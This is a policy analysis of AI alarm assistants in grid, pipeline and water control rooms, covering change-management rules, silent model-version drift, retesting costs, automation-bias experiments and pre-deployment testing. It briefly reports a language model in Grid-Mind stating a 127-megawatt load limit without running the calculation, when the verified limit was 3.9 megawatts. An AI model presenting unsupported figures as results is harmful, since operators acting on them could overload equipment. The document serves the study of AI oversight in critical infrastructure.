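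NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) explains that virtual machines start, move and patch themselves automatically, so a list of what staff once installed on a particular server is soon of little use. It also argues that the list of baseline items was insufficient, and that a longer one would need rewriting whenever technology changed.

NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments* (CIP-010-5) judges changes by their effect. It requires a utility to authorise those that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls". These controls are protections such as firewall rules, passwords and logging. A model that starts putting the wrong alarm first alters none of them, so this requirement would not cover the change.

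A numbered release of version A would probably still need authorisation, because the drafters give software updates as an example of a change that may affect a control. But the utility defines which changes qualify and could decide that a new weights file doesn't, so the new standard could let through more model changes than the old one. The drafters say utilities may keep using baselines.

CIP-010-5 is better in one respect. The current check on a file's source excludes custom software, which may include a model trained on one utility's logs. The new check covers "software" without that exclusion, so it would apply to the model if weights count as software.

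An AI intrusion detector is a harder case because it is itself a security control. The drafters wanted changes to antivirus settings to need authorisation, but not the regular signature updates, which tell the program what new threats look like. New weights for an AI detector might change what it flags far more than new signatures would, but a vendor could argue that they are the same kind of update.

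### How much behaviour changes between versions

This matters because new versions of a model can behave differently from old ones. Guo (2026) tested this in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* on a task unrelated to utilities, reviewing research papers. Twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed submissions to ICLR, an AI conference, using the conference's form, on which 3 or 4 out of 4 is a vote to accept. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share that Claude Opus would accept fell by 52 percentage points between version 4.6 and version 5.5. Gemini's fell by 53 points between two versions on 60 papers. No paper moved up in either comparison. Running the same version twice on the main sample of 24 papers changed at most five verdicts, so chance can't explain drops that large.

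An alarm vendor might well build its product on a similar score, asking the model to rate each alarm from 1 to 4 and putting everything rated 3 or above on the first screen. Guo's results suggest that the cut-off would be the weak point. On another 57 papers, the two Opus versions ranked the papers fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is identical), but the share they accepted differed by 44 points. After a model change, urgent alarms could therefore disappear from an operator's first screen even if the new model ranked them about as well as the old one. Telling both versions to accept roughly the top 30% didn't help, and the gap was then 79 points. Guo concludes that anyone using such a threshold has to revalidate it for each version.

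Those versions had different names, so a buyer who knew the name would at least know when to retest. Smaller updates can also change behaviour. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. Most updates left results steady or improved them, but 22.9% of cases got worse. Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that nobody had written into the instructions, nearly twice the rate for written ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write something a reader could skim. A vendor whose assistant happens to give short answers should therefore write "keep answers short" into its instructions.

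A model can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who questioned ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can switch that name to a newer model at any time. A name that includes a date is supposed to refer to a fixed model, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that results from one of these changed too. Its experiment measured how strongly a dated GPT-4o, acting as a judge, influenced another AI agent. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was zero in all eight runs in June.

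The researchers checked that they had used the same model name and procedure, and considered a silent update the only plausible explanation. But eight results of exactly zero could also mean that something in the connection had broken. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) provides even weaker evidence. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. This was a single function, and language models often give slightly different answers to the same request.

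In all these cases, a model changed while its name stayed the same, and the model ran on a developer's or cloud company's servers. They are therefore relevant to version B, where a vendor that rents its model might be as surprised by a change as the utility. Version A mostly avoids the problem because its weights are stored on the utility's own disk. Nobody has published a similar test on alarm logs, but new model versions probably affect alarm ranking too.

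### Fast patches and slow tests

Retesting takes time, but security updates are supposed to be quick, and the pressure to hurry has grown. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* describes CISA's November 30, 2026 warning that attackers are using AI agents to try more targets in less time. In one campaign from September, a group tried to sign in to Microsoft accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 attempts a minute. The usual response is to patch faster, for example within three days, but control rooms have never been able to do that.

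The CrowdStrike failure is the best-known reason for caution. On July 19, 2024, the security company sent a faulty file to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting intruders. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in several US states had trouble taking calls. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but crashed computers couldn't start properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand.

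The faulty file held data telling Falcon what to look for, much like the signature updates that NERC's drafters had left outside CIP-010-5 three months earlier. Many customers had stayed one or two versions behind so that others would find the bugs first, but that setting applied only to new versions of the program, and the data file went to everyone at once. A utility that carefully controls releases of its alarm assistant but accepts new weights as "just data" would be making the same mistake. CrowdStrike later began sending these files out in stages and gave customers more control over when they arrive.

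A delay of a few hours would have been enough to catch the faulty CrowdStrike file, because a spare computer loaded with it would have crashed within minutes. The incident is therefore no reason for utilities to hold back security updates for months. A bad alarm model is harder to catch because it keeps making plausible suggestions instead of crashing. To test it, a utility has to replay cases for which it already knows the right answer.

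Ampyx Cyber would resolve the conflict by making patching less urgent. The owner of a control system can do this by keeping it off the open internet and behind a single managed entry point. Patches for Version A could then usually wait a few weeks for testing. Version B needs an outside connection, and the vendor patches its own servers, so the utility doesn't have to do the work but has no say in the timing.

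### Remedies, and what they would cost

Five measures would deal with most of this, and four are fairly simple. The vendor would fix the version for an agreed period, warn the utility before changing it, and release the new version in stages, to one workstation before the rest of the control room. The utility would keep the old version so that it could go back. But a vendor may struggle to keep an old version available, since Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, as Guo notes. A fixed model also goes out of date as the network changes, and West Yost's *AI Guardrails #1*, a utility consultancy's account of the new risks, warns that traditional monitoring doesn't detect this. Fixing the version for six months to a year seems about right.

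The fifth is retesting. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of cases plus some fresh ones, and counting how often the new version chooses a different outcome from the old. Some differences are noise. In a 2023 comparison, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. If the utility tests on 200 recorded alarm sequences, those rates would produce about 6 to 14 differences. If the new assistant puts a different cause first in 40, an experienced operator should review those 40 and decide which version was right, since the new one may well be better.

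Rerunning only the cases most likely to go wrong would save time, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no dependable way to pick them. One warning sign scored 0.80 on one update and 0.59 on the next, on the same coding test. With version B, a utility could also send the same 200 sequences through a test account every week. That may be the only way to discover an unannounced change without the vendor's help, though it would miss a small one.

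The costs in the table are guesses for a cooperative with 20,000 customers that receives 12 updates a year. They are based on $94 an hour, the rate implied by TSA's estimate of what paperwork costs pipeline operators.

| Measure | Who requires it | Rough cost to the cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | No utility regulator; the FDA holds device makers to an agreed list of changes | No staff time, but perhaps a fee for version B |
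| Advance notice | No utility regulator; the FDA recommends describing changes to users | 12 hours a year ($1,100) |
| Retesting on local cases | NERC, for high-impact systems and security controls only; the FDA and the EU put accuracy testing on the maker | 80 hours to build the set ($7,500), then 48 hours a year ($4,500) |
| Staged release | No utility regulator | $5,000 for a second computer, then 24 hours a year ($2,250) |
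| Going back to the old version | No utility regulator, for a model that gives bad advice | 8 hours a year to practise ($750) |

TSA and EPA require none of the five for AI models, although a pipeline operator could write them into its security plan. State regulators are only beginning to ask. New York's order makes utilities disclose their pre-deployment testing, and the commission's chair has said they will file reports twice a year, although the order doesn't say so, according to Ampyx Cyber. An AI assistant updated monthly would go through about six versions between reports. A staff member also plans to propose that utilities update their inventories when they find new uses for AI, but a new model doing the same job isn't a new use.

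Auditors can ask a grid company for a vendor's records overnight during a site visit, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), and a company that can't produce them will often fail that part of the audit. The contract should therefore require the vendor to hand over test results and change records quickly.

In all, the cooperative would spend about $12,500 at the start and 92 hours a year, worth $8,600, on an assistant that might cost $50,000 a year to license. The money is probably easier to find than the hours, since a small utility may have only one person who could judge the results, and that person also works shifts. The simplest way to save time is to take fewer updates. If the vendor sent a new model every three months and security fixes separately in between, the work would fall to 36 hours a year. Operators would wait a little longer for improvements,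 but that seems acceptable when the version they already have works.

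## Does an operator's approval make up for an untested model?

No American rule requires a utility to retest an alarm assistant after every update if the assistant only advises, though retesting would show whether its advice is getting worse. NERC's guidance leaves the final decision to the operator, PHMSA's pipeline rules rely on a trained controller, and a state may see no need to review a dosing tool whose recommendations a licensed operator can ignore. The FDA, however, wants evidence from the maker even when a doctor makes the final decision. The disagreement is over whether a person's ability to reject the advice is enough protection, or whether someone should first measure how often the advice is wrong.

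### Why the operator may be enough

Operators can check an AI tool's suggestion against other sources. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes grid operators as highly trained engineers who mostly work out solutions by hand and then check them in a simulation tool. If the alarm assistant suggests restoring supply through a heavily loaded line, the operator can see the loading on another screen, and the simulation would show the overload. A water operator can run a jar test, and a pipeline controller can look at the next pressure sensor along the pipeline.

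Operators also have long experience of software that is sometimes wrong. Demand forecasts are off by some amount every day, and grid operators cope by keeping spare generation ready, without anyone certifying the forecast. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study of British air traffic controllers, found that controllers learn through daily work where they can and can't trust a tool, which a test before installation couldn't teach them.

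People don't accept whatever a computer suggests. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Both they and a group of West Point cadets were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance on automated advice and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that didn't find over-reliance used experts doing their own kind of work.

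The most relevant evidence for relying on an operator's approval comes from a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had expert operators work there with software that guided them through procedures. The operators handled a fault no worse as the software took on more of the work.

### What people do with wrong advice

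In that simulator, however, the software was never wrong. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues point out in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a valve in the simulated plant failed instead. The study therefore shows that good advice helps when equipment breaks, but not what the same crews would have done with bad advice. It had only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings suggested they felt less involved as automation increased.

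Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested how people handle bad advice from an automated aid. They had 56 engineering students run a space capsule's simulated life-support system, a task designed to resemble control-room work. When a valve stuck or a sensor failed, an alarm sounded and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. Fourteen students worked without the aid, and the other 42 had an aid that named the cause. The researchers warned those 42 that the aid could be wrong and that they should check it.

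The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row, then misdiagnosed the next one. Eighteen of the 42 students followed its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 found the correct cause of that fault.

Eleven of the 18 people who followed the bad advice had opened every reading they needed to expose the mistake. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted the wrong diagnosis and asked that student what the readings had shown. Of the five who had opened all the right readings, four couldn't recall them correctly, and three of those four remembered the gas flow as normal when it had been far too low. A control-room log might record that an operator viewed the raw alarms before accepting a suggestion, but it couldn't show whether the operator took them in.

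Seeing the aid fail helped more than a warning did. In the second experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen it make a mistake followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. But seeing one type of mistake may not prepare people for another. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, let some students experience missed alarms in training. When the aid later failed to announce a fault, 18% of them overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of those who had only heard that the aid might fail. When the aid then gave a false diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, and the training made no difference. Operators of the alarm assistant would need practice with cases where it names the wrong cause as well as cases where it buries an alarm.

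Professionals judge AI suggestions better than novices, but not by enough to show that their approval makes up for an untested model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), airline pilots chose where to divert a flight. Without AI, one pilot in eight picked a particular airport without considering its traffic, compared with six in eight when an AI recommended it. Groups of eight are too small to give a precise rate, but the direction matches the other experiments.

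Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from earlier studies that over-reliance on automation affects experts and teams too, and that instructions don't prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. An alarm screen with a one-click "accept" and a three-step "reject" would discourage corrections in the same way.

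None of these experiments tested how grid, pipeline or water operators respond to bad AI advice, and the rates vary from under 5% to over 70%. But the results make it hard to assume that an operator will catch nearly all bad advice.

### How often AI assistants are wrong about the grid

The need for a check depends on the quality of the advice, and language models still make many mistakes on engineering questions when they work without tools. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models on 200 power systems questions without calculators or other tools. The models got 39% right overall, though that average includes several small models. The best, GPT-5.4, got 73.5% overall but only 62.5% on questions about whether a network was exceeding its voltage or loading limits. Newer models would probably score higher.

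The models were also poor at recognising when they lacked the information to answer. In one category, they were right on 78% of the answerable questions and 41% of the unanswerable ones. This matters in a storm, when a failed communications link may block some alarms and the correct response may be that the cause isn't yet clear.

*Grid-Mind* (2026) reports that its developers asked a language model how much extra load one point on a standard test network could take. The model answered about 127 megawatts without running the calculation, but the verified limit was 3.9 megawatts. The developers now send such questions straight to the calculation program and scan the model's other answers for numbers that no calculation supports.

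Fatigue and trust in the model don't affect a check of this kind. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes such checks as becoming a central design principle for AI agents in power systems, and in Chowdhury and colleagues' work, GPT-5.4 did significantly better when it had a power-flow program or verified network data. For the alarm assistant, a program could check whether the suggested switching would overload a line. It would help much less with the diagnosis, because different faults can produce similar alarms.

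The Dutch grid operator TenneT already uses an AI tool, GridOptions, in a control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and proposes ways to reroute power around lines likely to overload. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool screens options with load-flow calculations and that even simple strategies could cut congestion on a line by 10% to 20%. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports that it shows evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one, to discourage both blind trust and blanket rejection. The control-room operator makes every decision, usually with hours to spare. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes such tools as still in their infancy in transmission control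 rooms.

*Grid-Mind* and *PS-HalluBench* report errors from tests, where nobody was about to act on the answers. Mistakes in live control rooms are harder to count, because if an operator accepts a bad suggestion, the record may show only an operator's error. To learn from such cases, a utility has to log what the assistant displayed, what the operator did and what turned out to be true.

### An assistant that is right 98% of the time

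Suppose the control room receives 500 alarms a day, and the assistant assigns each one a cause and a priority, getting both right 98% of the time. That would be good performance. A prototype in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) used language models to raise alarms about industrial machines, and 75% of its alarms were meaningful.

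The assistant would be wrong about 10 alarms a day, and the operator wouldn't know which 10. Checking all 500 alarms against the raw readings, at a minute each, would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, about a third of the day at a desk staffed around the clock. Checking 50 at random would find one of the mistakes on average.

The table applies the rates from the student experiments to those 10 daily mistakes.

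| Share of wrong advice accepted | Where the rate comes from | Mistakes accepted per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen the aid fail | 0.5 | about 170 |
| 20% | Manzey and colleagues, students who hadn't | 2 | about 750 |
| 43% | Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 4.3 | about 1,560 |
| 74% | Bahner and colleagues | 7.4 | about 2,700 |

The assistant could still be worth having. Students without an aid found the right cause about 91% of the time in the middle part of the first experiment. At that rate, a person working alone would get about 45 of the 500 alarms wrong, compared with 10 for an operator who accepted everything the assistant said. But some of those 10 would be mistakes that the unaided operator wouldn't have made, as with the fault that 13 of 14 students diagnosed correctly.

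An operator who saw several errors a day would soon become suspicious, so the lowest rate in the table may be the most realistic for routine alarms. Errors on urgent alarms would be much rarer. If five of the 500 alarms are urgent and the assistant is equally accurate on them, it gets one wrong every 10 days. If five operators share the desk, each would see such a mistake about once every seven weeks, and the assistant would be right on every urgent alarm they handled in between. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that more accurate automation tends to increase over-reliance, which makes its rare failures harder to catch.

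The average also doesn't show which alarms the assistant gets wrong. At 500 alarms a day, 98% accuracy allows 3,650 mistakes a year. If the assistant got all 2,000 alarms wrong in four storms of 500 alarms each, it could still reach 98% for the year by getting about 99.1% of the rest right. A buyer should ask for accuracy on urgent alarms and in storms, as well as the overall figure.

### What testing before use could look like

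The cheapest test is to replay past events. Engineers choose faults whose causes are now known, feed in the alarms at their original speed and compare the assistant's answers with those causes. A perfect score on 20 cases shows little, because a tool that is wrong 2% of the time would achieve one about two times in three. The same tool would get 150 cases in a row right only about 5% of the time. A utility with five urgent alarms a day would collect 150 in a month, though perhaps none of them would come from a storm.

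Replays can't show how the assistant performs on today's network, so Stewart and colleagues recommend running it alongside the operators for some months before anyone acts on its output. The operators should not be able to see its screen, because they might follow it. A 30-day trial would cover 15,000 alarms, about 300 of them misjudged. An engineer could review the cases in which the assistant and the operator disagreed, plus a random sample of those in which they agreed, since both can be wrong about the same alarm.

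Neither test shows what operators will do with bad advice. To find out, the utility needs a simulator trial in which the assistant makes deliberate mistakes. For example, half the operators could handle a storm with the assistant and half without it, and the assistant would name the wrong cause once, after a long run of correct answers. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describe what to measure in such a trial. They recorded how long an operator took to deal with a simulated grid problem, how many changes the operator made and how far the network remained outside its limits. They also tracked heart rate as a sign of mental effort and asked how much the operator trusted the tool, but they had tried the method on only one person.

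Even if all 12 operators in a small control room rejected the planted advice, the true rate of acceptance could still be as high as about 22%. Utilities could pool their results to reduce this uncertainty. The nuclear industry offers a precedent, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects data on licensed operators from simulator experiments and training scenarios.

A test can easily show that a tool can succeed without measuring how often it fails. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), researchers connected a language model to live readings from a reactor testbed. The model correctly attributed zero power output to a fully inserted control rod rather than a fault, and it flagged impossible readings such as negative flow. These results are impressive, but they come from one start-up procedure and can't give a failure rate.

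The utility should use the results to set written limits on use. If the assistant did well on single faults but the utility had too few storms to test, the utility could hide the ranking whenever more than 100 alarms arrive within 10 minutes. Operators would then lose the assistant just when they most want it, which gives the vendor a good reason to find more storm recordings.

### Who requires a test, and when automatic control changes the answer

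*New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* (2024), a white paper from a NERC subcommittee, explains that NERC can approve field tests, with waivers from its standards where necessary, only as part of a project to write or revise a standard. Utilities have no other formal process for safely testing a tool in live operations. The paper proposes voluntary trials led by NERC's regional bodies and lists AI among the technologies they could cover.

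The table compares what the rules described in earlier sections require before a tool is used. It covers tests of whether the tool's output is right and leaves out security tests.

| Rules | Tool that only advises | Tool that acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP standards | None | None |
| TSA pipeline directives | None | None |
| Ten States Standards, for water | Probably none | Six months' supervised running if the plant will be unattended |
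| EU AI Act | The maker tests accuracy if the tool is high-risk, which the alarm assistant probably isn't | The same duty, but the tool is more likely to be high-risk |
| FDA, for medical devices | Evidence before sale | Evidence before sale |
| CISA's joint guidance | Recommends testing away from live equipment | Recommends the same |

PHMSA's leak-detection rule for hazardous-liquid pipelines is a partial exception. The water and EU rows treat automatic control as the point at which the tool itself needs more scrutiny. That is reasonable, since nobody is left to reject a bad decision, but the move to automatic control is often gradual. Manzey and colleagues gave some students an aid that carried out the whole repair after one click. Those students ordered the right repair in 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for students who had to do more themselves, but they did fewer of the necessary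 checks on the most complex faults. They were also worse at keeping the system stable when the aid was taken away. If the alarm vendor adds a button that restores supply, an operator who presses it within seconds is much less of a check than one who has to plan the switching.

Utilities may also remove the person in stages. An energy-industry interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expects the industry to keep people in the loop at first and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. A high approval rate could make that confidence misplaced. If operators accepted every correct suggestion from the assistant that is right 98% of the time, and 43% of the wrong ones, they would accept 98.9% of all suggestions. A manager could take that rate as proof that the assistant is ready to act alone, even though it includes more than four undetected mistakes a day.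 Only comparing the suggestions with the true causes would reveal those mistakes.

Automatic control needs more testing when a mistake can do harm quickly. A water plant usually has hours to catch a bad alum dose, but a breaker that opens wrongly can overload another line within seconds. The utility therefore has to find the mistakes in a breaker-control tool before switching the tool on.
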